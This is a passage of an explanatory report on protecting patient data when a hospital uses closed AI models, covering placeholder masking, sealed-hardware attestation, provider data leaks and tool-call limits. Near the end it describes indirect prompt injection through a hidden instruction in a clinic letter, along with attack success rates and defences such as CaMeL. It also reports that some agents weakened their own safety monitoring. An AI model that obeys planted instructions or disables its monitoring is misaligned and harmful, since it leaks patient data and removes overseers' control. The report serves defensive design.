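A paraphrase is of little use when the system has to act, because nobody can recover an exact order number from "a recent order". *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses placeholders that a program can reverse. In the paper's example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and wants to know how much she will have left. The local model replaces the amounts with the labels BALANCE and RENT. The closed model can still plan to call subtract(BALANCE, RENT). A program on Alice's device then puts the real amounts back and gets $234.

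Placeholders such as BALANCE and RENT work better than false amounts when a task involves arithmetic. Suppose the device replaces $1,234 with $1,500 and $1,000 with $980. The closed model can subtract the false amounts itself and answer $520. The device has a table for converting 1,500 and 980 back to the real values, but the table has no entry for 520, so the device cannot recover the right answer. With placeholders, the closed model has no numbers to subtract, so the subtraction must wait until a tool has the real values.

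Yuan and colleagues compared altered numbers with placeholders on school maths problems. With altered numbers, a single closed model got 1% to 3% of the problems right, or 62% to 70% if the system also reran every calculation on the real values. The same model got 86% right with placeholders, and the full PAAC system got 99.3%.

PAAC works as follows.

1. The local model reads the request along with the user's privacy policy, a checklist of what counts as private. It proposes a placeholder for each private item and writes a masked version of the text. If the data comes in labelled fields, as in a customer record, ordinary code does this from the field names without using a model.
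2. Code checks the proposal by putting the real values back into the masked text. If the result matches the original exactly, the code accepts the whole proposal. Otherwise it keeps only the placeholders whose values really occur in the original, and masks the original with those.
3. Code adds the accepted pairs to a table on the device. It never changes or deletes an entry, and it applies the whole table to each text before sending it to the closed model. An item that the local model has found once therefore stays masked, even if the model overlooks it later.
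4. The closed model receives the masked request, a list of tools and the masked history of the task. It replies with its reasoning, the tool calls it wants and a signal if it thinks the task is finished.
5. Code on the device replaces the placeholders in those calls with real values and runs them.
6. The local model reads the results of that step, summarises them and gives its own view on whether the task is finished. The system masks the summary in the same way and sends it to the closed model.
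7. The loop ends when both models consider the task finished, or after ten rounds. The local model then writes the answer using the real values.

The local model only proposes replacements, and fixed code makes them, so a mistake by the local model can't unmask anything already in the table. It can still mislead the closed model, though. In one trace the researchers published, the local model labelled "square footage" as a symptom and "warehouse" as a city. If it labelled a drug dose as a body weight, the closed model couldn't detect the error.

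Both models must agree to stop because the closed model has the whole plan but not the real results, while the local model has the real results for only the latest step. Yuan and colleagues compared this rule with letting either model decide alone, in 12 combinations of benchmark and planning method. The joint rule had the highest average accuracy in seven, tied for highest in three and was beaten in two.

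### What PAAC gains and what it costs

The main tests ran Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the device and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the closed model. The tasks were 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service problems from τ²-Bench, and 20 research questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Leakage here is the share of the request's private items that appear word for word in what the closed model receives.

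Yuan and colleagues compared PAAC with three alternatives. One was Gemini alone behind pattern-based redaction, software that looks for standard items such as names, dates and phone numbers. The others were PAPILLON and PRISM, both extended to work through a task step by step. PRISM replaces private items with random substitutes. The table shows accuracy and then leakage under the strictest privacy policy.

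| System | Airline | Retail | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with pattern-based redaction | 66.7%, 49.9% | 28.4%, 51.5% | 23.3%, 15.1% |
| PAPILLON, extended | 54.7%, 94.4% | 39.8%, 95.5% | 35.0%, 86.7% |
| PRISM, extended | 48.0%, 56.4% | 10.5%, 55.3% | 16.7%, 47.0% |
| PAAC | 64.0%, 15.7% | 58.5%, 16.2% | 31.7%, 20.0% |

Yuan and colleagues report that, averaged over privacy levels, PAAC improved accuracy by 15% to 36% over the earlier two-model systems and leaked two to six times less. Its results against plain redaction were more mixed. Redaction was about as accurate on the airline tasks and leaked less on GAIA, although PAAC reached 60.0% accuracy on GAIA with a different planning method, at 21.0% leakage.

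PAPILLON's leakage rate was 7.5% in its own test and around 95% on the customer-service tasks. One likely reason is that an agent can't change a booking without the booking number, so a paraphrase that hides the number makes the task fail. The two tests also used different requests and different definitions of private information, so leakage rates are only worth comparing within a single test.

PAAC also solved fewer tasks when it masked data. Without any masking, it solved 84.7% of the airline tasks and 89.8% of the retail ones, and the strictest policy lowered those rates by about 21 and 31 percentage points. That may be the best trade-off among the systems tested, but it is a large loss for anyone who needs the tasks done correctly.

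All these methods depend on finding the private items in the first place. If the local model finds a share r of them, then on average

leaked items ≥ (1 − r) × private items

however well the system hides the ones it found. A record with 20 private items and a model that finds 90% of them will leak at least two.

Local models are better than fixed patterns at finding some kinds of sensitive data and worse at finding others. In puzzles about family relationships, pattern-based redaction leaked 39.4% of the names and PAAC leaked none. In questions about company reports full of figures, PAAC leaked 54.8% of the private items and pattern-based redaction leaked 2.6%. A deployer could run both and mask whatever either one finds, though this would sometimes hide information the closed model needs.

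On 1,000 texts in which people had marked the private items, PAAC had the lowest overall leakage of any method tested, at 9.7%. But it still missed 23.4% of login credentials and 14.6% of names, and the miss rate for names is probably too high for hospital use.

PAAC also assumes that the closed model's vendor follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. To test how much such a vendor could learn, Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the masked values. It recovered 0.7% of them in the maths problems and none in two other sets of questions.

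A closed model that doesn't follow its instructions could expose much more, because it chooses the tool calls and the device fills in the real values before running them. For example, it could request a web page with PATIENT_NAME in the address, and the device would send the real name to whoever runs that page. A deployer with sensitive data should therefore send real values only to tools on its own machines.

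### What redaction misses

Placeholders reveal some information by design. They hide how much rent Alice pays from the closed model, but not the fact that she pays rent. The unmasked text can reveal more. In one literature question, PAAC masked the date but left in a description of a mansion with seven gables. Gemini identified Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel from the description and gave its year of publication as 1851.

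People can be recognised in the same way, from details that are harmless on their own, called indirect identifiers or quasi-identifiers. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, August 2026), by three of the researchers behind PAPILLON, collected 166 real chatbot requests in which people had disclosed something about themselves, sometimes without a name or other direct identifier. One person asked for website text for a piano shop in Nashville. The request named nobody, but few people own a piano shop there, so the details narrow down who that person could be.

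The researchers measured this risk with k-anonymity, where k is the number of people who fit everything in the text. They estimated it by multiplication:

k ≈ population × share with the first trait × share of those with the second trait × ...

Suppose a hospital serves 200,000 people, of whom 4% are aged 75 to 79. If 5% of those take warfarin, and 4% of the warfarin patients also take the dementia drug donepezil, then k is 200,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 16. (These percentages are invented. In the study, a language model supplied the population figures from what it had learned in training.)

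To make the results easier to compare, the researchers converted k into a score out of 100:

100 × log k ÷ log 400,000,000

The 400 million is a rough count of English speakers, used whenever a text contained too little information for an estimate. A score of 50 means 20,000 people fit the description. The hospital's group of 16 would score 14.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg then tuned PAPILLON's prompts for six local models, rewarding good answers and large values of k. They tested the tuned prompts on the same 237 requests used in 2024. They left direct leakage out of the reward but measured it afterwards.

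| Local model | Quality, before and after | Direct leakage, before and after | Anonymity score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2, 67.4 | 29.1%, 11.0% | 94.7, 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7, 82.8 | 24.9%, 35.8% | 96.0, 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4, 79.7 | 35.1%, 66.5% | 93.7, 89.4 |

Direct leakage rose for four of the six models, so rewarding anonymity doesn't replace checking that names are gone. The anonymity scores hardly changed for most models, and they look more reassuring than they should. Li and colleagues did not check the estimates against real population data, and a text that the estimator can't handle may get the full 400 million. Averages also hide the people most at risk. If one person in 20 were uniquely identifiable and everyone else perfectly hidden, the average would still be 95. The measure would probably be more useful for flagging individual records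 that put someone at risk.

### Long records

The hospital's local model can still miss a drug on page 40 of a record, and redaction doesn't fix that. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) showed that small models handle long documents much better when a stronger model divides up the work. The closed model receives the question but not the document. It writes a program that cuts the document into short pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as "find the total revenue for 2015". The local model works through the pieces in parallel and skips any that contain nothing relevant. The system sends its answers to the closed model, which either gives a final answer or writes another round of instructions.

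With Llama 8B and GPT-4o, this kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy on financial, medical and scientific documents at 18% of the cost, counting the local model as free. On questions about long medical records, the pair got 74.0% right, compared with 74.8% for GPT-4o with the whole record and 46.8% for Llama alone. When the two models simply exchanged messages, with only Llama reading the record, they got 63.5%. Llama had difficulty with long texts and multi-part instructions.

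Narayan and colleagues wanted to save money and did not address privacy. Each answer sent to the closed model includes an explanation and a citation from the document, which a deployer would also have to mask. The hospital can avoid that problem because it asks the same question about every patient. Its engineers could write the splitting program once and have the open-weight model look for drugs page by page, without sending any data outside the hospital at that stage.

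### Charts, recordings and screens

Some closed services accept only an image or a sound file, so they can't be sent masked text. *RECAST* (Pei, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) handles questions about charts and speech. A local model first turns the chart or recording into text. A second local model changes the names and the subject, and code replaces most of the numbers. The system then draws a new chart or has a synthetic voice read the new text aloud. For example, a chart of a company's sales might become a chart of library visits.

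Altered numbers work here because the closed model returns a program instead of an answer. In Alice's case, the device would get back the formula 1,500 − 980, replace those numbers with the real amounts and run it.

The system answered 75.1% of 4,000 questions correctly, which is 92.4% of the accuracy the same closed model had with the original charts and recordings. A judging model found traces of the original content in 7.95% of requests. That figure is a share of whole requests, so it can't be compared with PAPILLON's 7.5%, which is a share of private items. On charts, the system got 70.2% right, compared with 62.8% for the best local model working alone.

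These results are usable for arithmetic on charts and speech, but they don't carry over easily to medicine. The system leaves whole numbers from 0 to 15 unchanged, and many drug doses fall in that range. It preserves the order of similar-sized numbers but not their ratios, so the closed model could not detect a dangerously high blood test result. Pei and colleagues also use outside services to help build the new charts and voices. Those services receive only altered content, but the leakage figure doesn't cover what they receive.

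Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, describe a much simpler rule for an agent that operates phone apps. A local model does the work and checks every few steps whether it is still on track. It calls a larger cloud model only if it has gone off track and the current context contains no sensitive data. This rule reduced cloud calls by over 40%. The drawback is that the local model gets no help with tasks that involve sensitive data, which include nearly every task in a hospital.

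### The hospital's list before and after

The hospital can't mask everything, because it uses the closed model for drug information, and the model can't check whether two drugs interact if their names are replaced with DRUG_1 and DRUG_2. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a travel planner that can't use information about a city whose name is hidden.

On medical exam questions, PAAC got 87.7% right with masking and 88.7% without, and leaked 16.6% of the private items. In the published example, the local model masked the patient's drugs, but the answer depended on a kidney biopsy that was still in the text. Masking could reduce accuracy more on a question about drug interactions, because the answer would depend on the drugs themselves.

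The safest approach for the hospital is to send the closed model a short form with fixed fields and no free text. Code fills in the form and accepts a drug only if it appears in a standard dictionary of medicines. No field accepts a person's name, so a name that the open-weight model overlooked can't reach the closed model. However, a relevant remark, such as a note about heavy drinking, is also lost unless the form has a field for it.

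This is an invented record, with what the closed model would receive.

| Item | In the hospital's record | Sent to the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Margaret Ellis, number 4471902 | PATIENT_1 |
| Date of birth | 4 March 1951 | Aged 75 to 79 |
| Address | 12 Linden Street, Harwick | Nothing |
| Diagnoses | Irregular heartbeat, Alzheimer's disease, urinary infection | Nothing |
| Kidney function | 41 mL/min | Moderately reduced |
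| Current drugs | Warfarin 4 mg, bisoprolol 2.5 mg and donepezil 10 mg, each once a day | The same |
| New prescription | Co-trimoxazole 960 mg twice a day for seven days | The same |
| Nurse's note | Daughter Ruth collects the tablets | Nothing |

The closed model can flag that the antibiotic co-trimoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin. The hospital's program restores the patient's name before the pharmacist reads the warning. The exact kidney function value stays in the hospital, where the fixed dosing rules use it.

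The closed model can still infer that PATIENT_1 probably has Alzheimer's disease, because doctors prescribe donepezil for little else. The hospital could leave donepezil off the list, but then the check would miss its interaction with bisoprolol. Both drugs can slow the heart, so a pharmacist would want to know that the patient takes them together.

The vendor also knows which hospital sent the request and when. If about 16 people in the area fit the description, perhaps only one of them went home that afternoon. Someone at the vendor would still need outside information to connect the list to Margaret Ellis, but a neighbour or a local news story might provide it.

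The hospital could reveal less by sending the drugs two at a time, without the patient's age, and mixing in pairs from other patients. Four drugs make six pairs, and no single request would show the whole list. But this would do little more than reproduce the interaction tables pharmacists already have. A strong model is most useful for judging the whole combination in a patient of this age with weak kidneys, and for that it needs the full list. To get that judgment, the hospital has to send the closed model enough to infer the dementia, and rely on protected hardware or the vendor's promises to keep the information from spreading.

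## Sealed hardware and promises not to keep data

When the hospital sends its list to the closed model, it doesn't want the vendor's staff to read about Margaret Ellis's medicines, and the vendor wants to keep its weights secret because anyone who copied them would have the model. Yet the computer that produces the answer needs both the list and the weights in readable form. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, says they could not yet cope with large models in 2025.

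The paper describes an alternative called a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that hides data and code from the rest of the machine and its operator. Encrypted data enters, the hardware decrypts it inside, and only encrypted results come out. The hardware also disables the debugging tools normally used to inspect a running program. The hospital's list and the vendor's weights can be used together there, and the cloud company that owns the machine can assure both sides that its staff can't see either one.

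### How a machine proves what it is running

A sealed area doesn't protect prompts if the program inside saves them to a disk, so the hospital needs to know which program is running before it sends anything. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running, is meant to provide that information.

It relies on hashing, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. As the machine starts, a security chip takes the fingerprint of each program before it runs and combines it with a running value:

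new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

If someone has altered the operating system, the value becomes wrong at that step and stays wrong, because software that loads later can't restore the expected value. The chip signs the final value with a key that never leaves the hardware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain how this protects the weights, which the vendor stores in encrypted form.

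1. The program in the sealed area creates a new pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to lock a message, but only the program holds the private key that opens it.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that includes the public key.
3. A key server, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the final value with the one for the approved program.
4. If they match, the server locks the weights' key with the public key and sends it over. The program unlocks it and decrypts the weights.

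The hospital can protect its list in much the same way. Its software checks the attestation, then encrypts the list with the public key so only the approved program can read it.

The hospital learns little from a matching fingerprint unless it knows what the approved program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles that code gets the same file and can compare fingerprints. Without one, a vendor could publish harmless code and run a version with a few extra lines that copy the data.

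### One request through Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines how the company might apply these ideas to Claude, in a design it calls an early research sketch. A request from the hospital would travel as follows.

1. The request is already in encrypted form when it reaches Anthropic.
2. An API server, the machine that receives customers' requests, decrypts the list, converts it to tokens, does most of the routine processing and encrypts it again.
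3. The encrypted list goes to the inference server, which runs the model. Most of the software there counts as untrusted, because engineers change it often, and it can only pass the list along.
4. A small program called the loader, in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the list and hands it to the AI chip. The loader runs only code that carries a signature from Anthropic's build system, which shows that several engineers have reviewed it.
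5. The loader encrypts the answer and returns it through the API server to the hospital.

Anthropic would store the model weights encrypted, and only the loader would decrypt them, after a key server had verified the loader.

Under this design, the hospital has to take more on trust than the vendor does. The list is readable both on the API server and in the loader, and Anthropic considers the API server's security equally important but does not describe it. Anthropic would also run the key server that determines which machines are trustworthy, though it is exploring ways to let other parties check the code and run their own key servers. Because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, Anthropic would rely on cloud companies to secure the buildings and the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

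### What an outsider can check

OpenPCC, an open-source framework that Confident Security released in 2025, gives the sender much more to check. It is modeled on Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. The sender's own software verifies the attestation before it releases the prompt, and anyone can read the code on both sides. Requests also pass through a relay, so the operator can't easily tell which customer sent them. That would address one of the hospital's remaining worries, that the vendor knows where each list came from. But the hospital can use OpenPCC with a closed model only if the vendor chooses to run the model that way.

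The Canadian company Cohere sells a closed system called Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. On September 16, 2026, it added sealed hardware at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the protection covers the main processor, from Intel or AMD, and the NVIDIA chips that run the model. Intel's attestation service holds the expected fingerprints, so a company other than Cohere can confirm that a machine started in the approved state.

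Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. This matters to a hospital because by the time a report arrives with the answer, the list has already been sent. Cohere had also not yet published the software that serves its models, though it plans to. Until it does, customers can confirm that the approved program is running but cannot read its code to see what it does.

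| | Anthropic's sketch | OpenPCC | Cohere's Model Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Early research | Open-source software | On sale with sealed hardware since September 2026 |
| Who checks the machine | Anthropic's key server | The sender's software | Intel's service, and customers who use the reports |
| Who can read the serving code | Anthropic's engineers | Anyone | Cohere, until it publishes the code |
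| Where the prompt is readable | API server and loader | Sealed area | Sealed area, according to Cohere |

OpenAI was further behind. It introduced a product called Private Inference at its developer conference on September 29, 2026 (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026), and on November 25 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing it. OpenAI's product page still described it as an alpha, an early test version, and gave no price (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试“私密推理*, 2026), so a hospital choosing a system that winter could not have planned to use it.

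Speed is a minor objection to sealed hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrank as inputs grew. Phala, which sells sealed inference, measured a slowdown below 7% for most ordinary requests in a 2024 benchmark and attributed it mainly to moving data between the processor and the AI chip. NVIDIA advertises nearly identical throughput with and without protection on its newer Blackwell chips.

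### What attestation leaves out

Attestation identifies a program, but it doesn't show that the program is free of flaws or that its answer is right. The hospital could receive a valid attestation along with an answer that overlooks warfarin. It also may not learn which model answered, because one approved loader can run many models.

A flaw in approved code can expose data even on sealed hardware. NEAR AI, which sells sealed inference, reported in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder broke in through SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. On November 8, 2026, the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The company found no sign that anyone had read stored private chats, but the intruder did download account details for about 100 users.

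Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the break-in to two mistakes. SGLang has a command for loading new weights that can run incoming data as code, so operators are supposed to protect it with an administrator's password, but NEAR AI never set one. A second flaw, in the company's own proxy, let a request from outside reach the command. The hardware worked properly throughout, but the program it protected would accept commands from outsiders.

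NEAR AI had published its code, and an outside reviewer nearly caught the problem. teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version since July. It noted the missing password in August and, in September, that only the proxy kept outsiders away from the commands. But it missed both the command that could run code and the hole in the proxy. Miller, who also audits such systems as a volunteer, knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these services, and of no provider whose bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) cover it. Publishing code lets outsiders review it, but someone still has to pay for enough skilled reviewers.

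Sealed hardware can't protect data outside it, either. Venice, a reseller, offers end-to-end encryption to models that run on other companies' sealed machines. The customer encrypts the question properly, but the key for encrypting the answer is sent in an unprotected field that Venice's server rewrites on every request. A dishonest employee, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported the problem in November. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed it.

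### Attacks on the hardware itself

Everything above assumes that nobody can obtain the signing keys inside the chip. In October 2025, two groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protection. Battering RAM, by a team that included researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory and redirects the encrypted data. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to attack newer machines.

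TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and work out a secret key. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, a dishonest operator could run an ordinary machine, read every prompt and still send customers a valid-looking statement that the hardware is sealed. The paper also shows that the attack undermines attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips, which depends on the processor beside them.

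Intel and AMD say their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limitation is easier to accept when the server is in a large cloud company's guarded building than when it belongs to someone the hospital has never heard of. Sealed hardware reduces the number of people the hospital has to trust, but the hospital still has to trust anyone who can open the server's case.

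### Promises not to keep data

Most customers of closed models rely on a contract instead. Under zero data retention, the provider reads the prompt to answer it but promises not to store the prompt or the answer. This needs no special hardware. A customer may be able to sue if the provider breaks this promise, but it is difficult to find out whether that has happened.

Providers can also change their terms. In September 2026, Kerner cited reports that Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, which few hospitals could do.

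Vendors find it hard to give up retention entirely because they use stored data to look for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been working on ways around this, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic's arrangement, announced in September, keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and sends any warnings straight to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the data. OpenAI's version combines zero retention with automated safety checks that its staff can complete without seeing the content. Either would keep the hospital's lists away from the vendor's employees, although the vendor's software would still process them in readable form.

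### Planting fake secrets to catch thieves

In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos tested whether providers keep such promises. Its chief research officer published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working login keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts, a kind of bait that security staff call a canary. Nobody had an honest reason to use the keys, so a login attempt meant that someone had read the prompt, and the key showed which prompt it was.

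Attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys, and the attackers began trying some of the keys within hours. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the requests stolen in the other two breaches included some marked for zero retention. A promise to delete data after use does not protect it from an attacker who copies it while the server is processing it.

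Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, which Dragos did not name, requests go to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and that reseller can turn on logging and keep the requests. The resellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, trying the stolen logins one at a time.

Dragos also found that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. On November 24, the Chinese company MiniMax published a notice about similar behavior. It said its security monitoring had copied links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. It says it found no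 sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders. If MiniMax's account is right, its security monitoring caused the failure to keep the zero-retention promise.

The campaign could detect only thieves who used the login keys planted as bait. Someone who collected medical details and ignored the keys would have gone unnoticed, so three breaches is a minimum. But the figures don't measure the odds that any one customer's prompt will leak, since Dragos chose which services to test and how often.

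### What OpenRouter did

Many of the affected requests reached their hosts through OpenRouter, the marketplace whose traffic figures appeared earlier. On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified every customer who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model), in some cases only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

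OpenRouter is adapting the canary method for regular use and looking for providers that forward requests to someone else. Both steps suggest that its zero-retention label was previously based largely on providers' own claims.

OpenRouter had not named the three providers by December 1. Miller, relying on a post on X, says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. They may not be the same three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter links to a notice from another host, Together, about prompts that leaked in June and July, and Together is not on Miller's list.

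Phala's is the surprising name, because it sells only sealed inference. Miller argues that the sealed hardware, used properly, should have stopped the theft. But the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the sealed area. An open-source developer had already reported production traffic passing through software in that mode. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and customers who arrive through a marketplace may never check an attestation themselves. The hospital's program should check the attestation before every request and refuse to send the list if the check fails.

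Dragos recommends choosing the host directly and avoiding reseller marketplaces, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. Every company along the route can read the whole prompt unless the sender has encrypted it for a sealed machine. Buying directly from the vendor leaves the fewest companies in between, but some exposure remains, since Dragos recorded large American providers opening its bait links too. The hospital could run its own small canary campaign by sending invented patient cases with bait links through the same account. These would have to be separate requests because the hospital's usual form has no room for a link.

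### Closed models on the customer's own machines

A vendor can also install its model where the customer keeps its data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the uses of sealed hardware, because a vendor could install encrypted weights there that the customer can't read. Google began selling Gemini this way in August 2025, for machines with no outside network connection.

Some governments already base their rules for AI use on where the model runs. Taiwan's guidelines for its central government bar staff from entering confidential or personal information into generative AI, but allow some use of models in closed installations on government premises once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. Hong Kong tells its officials not to put classified or personal data into external AI services.

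Such an installation would solve most of the hospital's privacy problem. The closed model could read Margaret Ellis's full record, including the nurse's note, and nobody would have to decide what to mask. The risk of physical attack would then shift to the vendor, because its weights would be on a machine that the hospital's staff could open. A cautious vendor might therefore decline to install its best model there.

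Control over updates depends largely on whether the machine is connected to the vendor. If it has to fetch the key to the weights from the vendor's server each time it starts, the vendor can stop the model by withholding the key, even though the hospital owns the hardware. The vendor may also be able to send new versions whenever it likes, unless the contract prevents that. On a disconnected machine the key has to be available locally, so the vendor can't switch the model off remotely, but it can't fix a newly discovered flaw remotely either. The hospital's engineers would carry in each update by hand after testing it on old cases, and could keep a version that works for as long as the licence allowed. They still couldn't retrain the model themselves, as they could with an open-weight one.

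## Limiting what the models can do

So far, the hospital's models have only produced text for a pharmacist to read. Suppose the hospital wants the system to do some of the follow-up work. A pharmacist who sees the warning about Margaret Ellis's antibiotic could ask it to look up her latest blood test, draft a change to the prescription and email the final medication list to her family doctor. A model would do each of these through a tool call, which is a request that ordinary software carries out.

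If the hospital's mail program refuses any address that isn't in its register of doctors, the model can't email a list to any other address. Instructing the model to email a list only to the patient's doctor is less reliable. The model would usually comply, but an instruction is only more text in its input, and its effect depends on the model's training and everything else the model reads. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), which is a good reason to put limits where a model can't change them.

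NVIDIA (2026), which sells hardware for such limits, compares them to web browsers, which made the web safer by isolating each page so that nobody had to trust the people who wrote it. The comparison is fair, but a software limit stops only what its author anticipated. For example, the hospital's address rule would still let the model send one patient's list to another patient's doctor.

### One tool call from start to finish

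If the pharmacist asks the system to send Margaret Ellis's list to her doctor, the call could go through these steps.

1. The model proposes the call by writing the name of a tool and its arguments, such as send_list(4471902, harwick_surgery). Nothing has happened yet, because the model can't send email itself.
2. Software checks identity and permission. It looks up which pharmacist is logged in and whether that person may see this record. The system also has its own account, with fewer rights than the pharmacist's, and the call continues only if both accounts have permission.
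3. A policy rule checks the arguments. The system may be allowed to send lists in general but not to send this list to this address, so the rule compares the address with the one registered for this patient's doctor.
4. A person approves the call if the hospital couldn't undo it. Nobody can recall an email, so the pharmacist sees the exact list and address before confirming. Looking up a blood test doesn't need approval.
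5. The tool runs in isolation. The process that sends the email can reach the mail server but not the internet or other patients' files.
6. Software logs the proposal, the result of each check and the name of whoever approved it. It logs refused calls too, and keeps the log where the model can't edit it.

The software has to run exactly the call the pharmacist approved. If the model could change the address afterwards, the approval would be worthless. The hospital should also ask for approval sparingly, because a pharmacist who confirms 200 harmless look-ups a day will probably stop reading them.

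### Instructions hidden in a letter

Margaret Ellis's record might include a letter from an outside clinic with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to send her medication list to another address. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but a model would read it and might follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in material the model reads instead of entering it directly.

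*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes three kinds of defence. Developers can train the model to resist malicious instructions in incoming text, filter or mark that text, or put limits in the software around the model. Training and filtering generally depend on behaviour the model has learned, so they can't guarantee protection.

The researchers planted instructions in 949 test cases per model. Without limits in the surrounding software, the attack succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Newer models clearly resist these attacks better, but GPT-5.5's result may be due more to the attacks chosen for the test than to the model itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every leading model they tried. A low rate can also result from a model's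 limited ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite obeyed only 2.1% of the planted instructions, but it also completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and decides which tools to call. A second model reads the untrusted material and answers questions about it, but can't call tools. The hidden line in the clinic's letter would reach only the reading model, which can't send email.

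That protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. If the planner uses the reading model to find the doctor's address, and the reading model returns the attacker's address instead, a permitted tool call sends the list to the wrong person.

### How CaMeL tracks data

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the pharmacist asked the system to find the doctor's address in the clinic's letter and send the list there, the program might look like this:

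```
letter = read_letter(patient)
address = reader("Find the doctor's email address", letter)
send_list(patient, address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. The planner never receives the letter or the address, and it finishes the program before anything opens the letter, so the hidden text can't add a fourth line.

The interpreter attaches tags to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the value came from, its sources, and who may read it, its readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags:

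sources of the result = every source of every input

readers of the result = only those who may read all the inputs

The address above therefore still has the tag "outside letter", even though the hospital's own model extracted it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The hospital could write policies to block two kinds of data flow. One would stop untrusted data from being used as a sensitive argument, so send_list would reject an address that came from a letter. The other would stop private data from reaching anyone not permitted to read it, so the list couldn't go to an outside researcher even if the pharmacist had typed the address. Showing the pharmacist a summary of the letter would break neither policy.

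An attacker can still influence choices already written into the program. If the program alerts the doctor when a blood test result is above a certain value, a false value in the letter can trigger or suppress the alert. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.

The design suits a deployer that mixes models. Planning probably takes the most skill, and the planner doesn't need the patient's record, so the hospital could use the closed model as the planner and run its open-weight model on site to read the letters. The hospital would have to test that pairing itself, because Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for both jobs.

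### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

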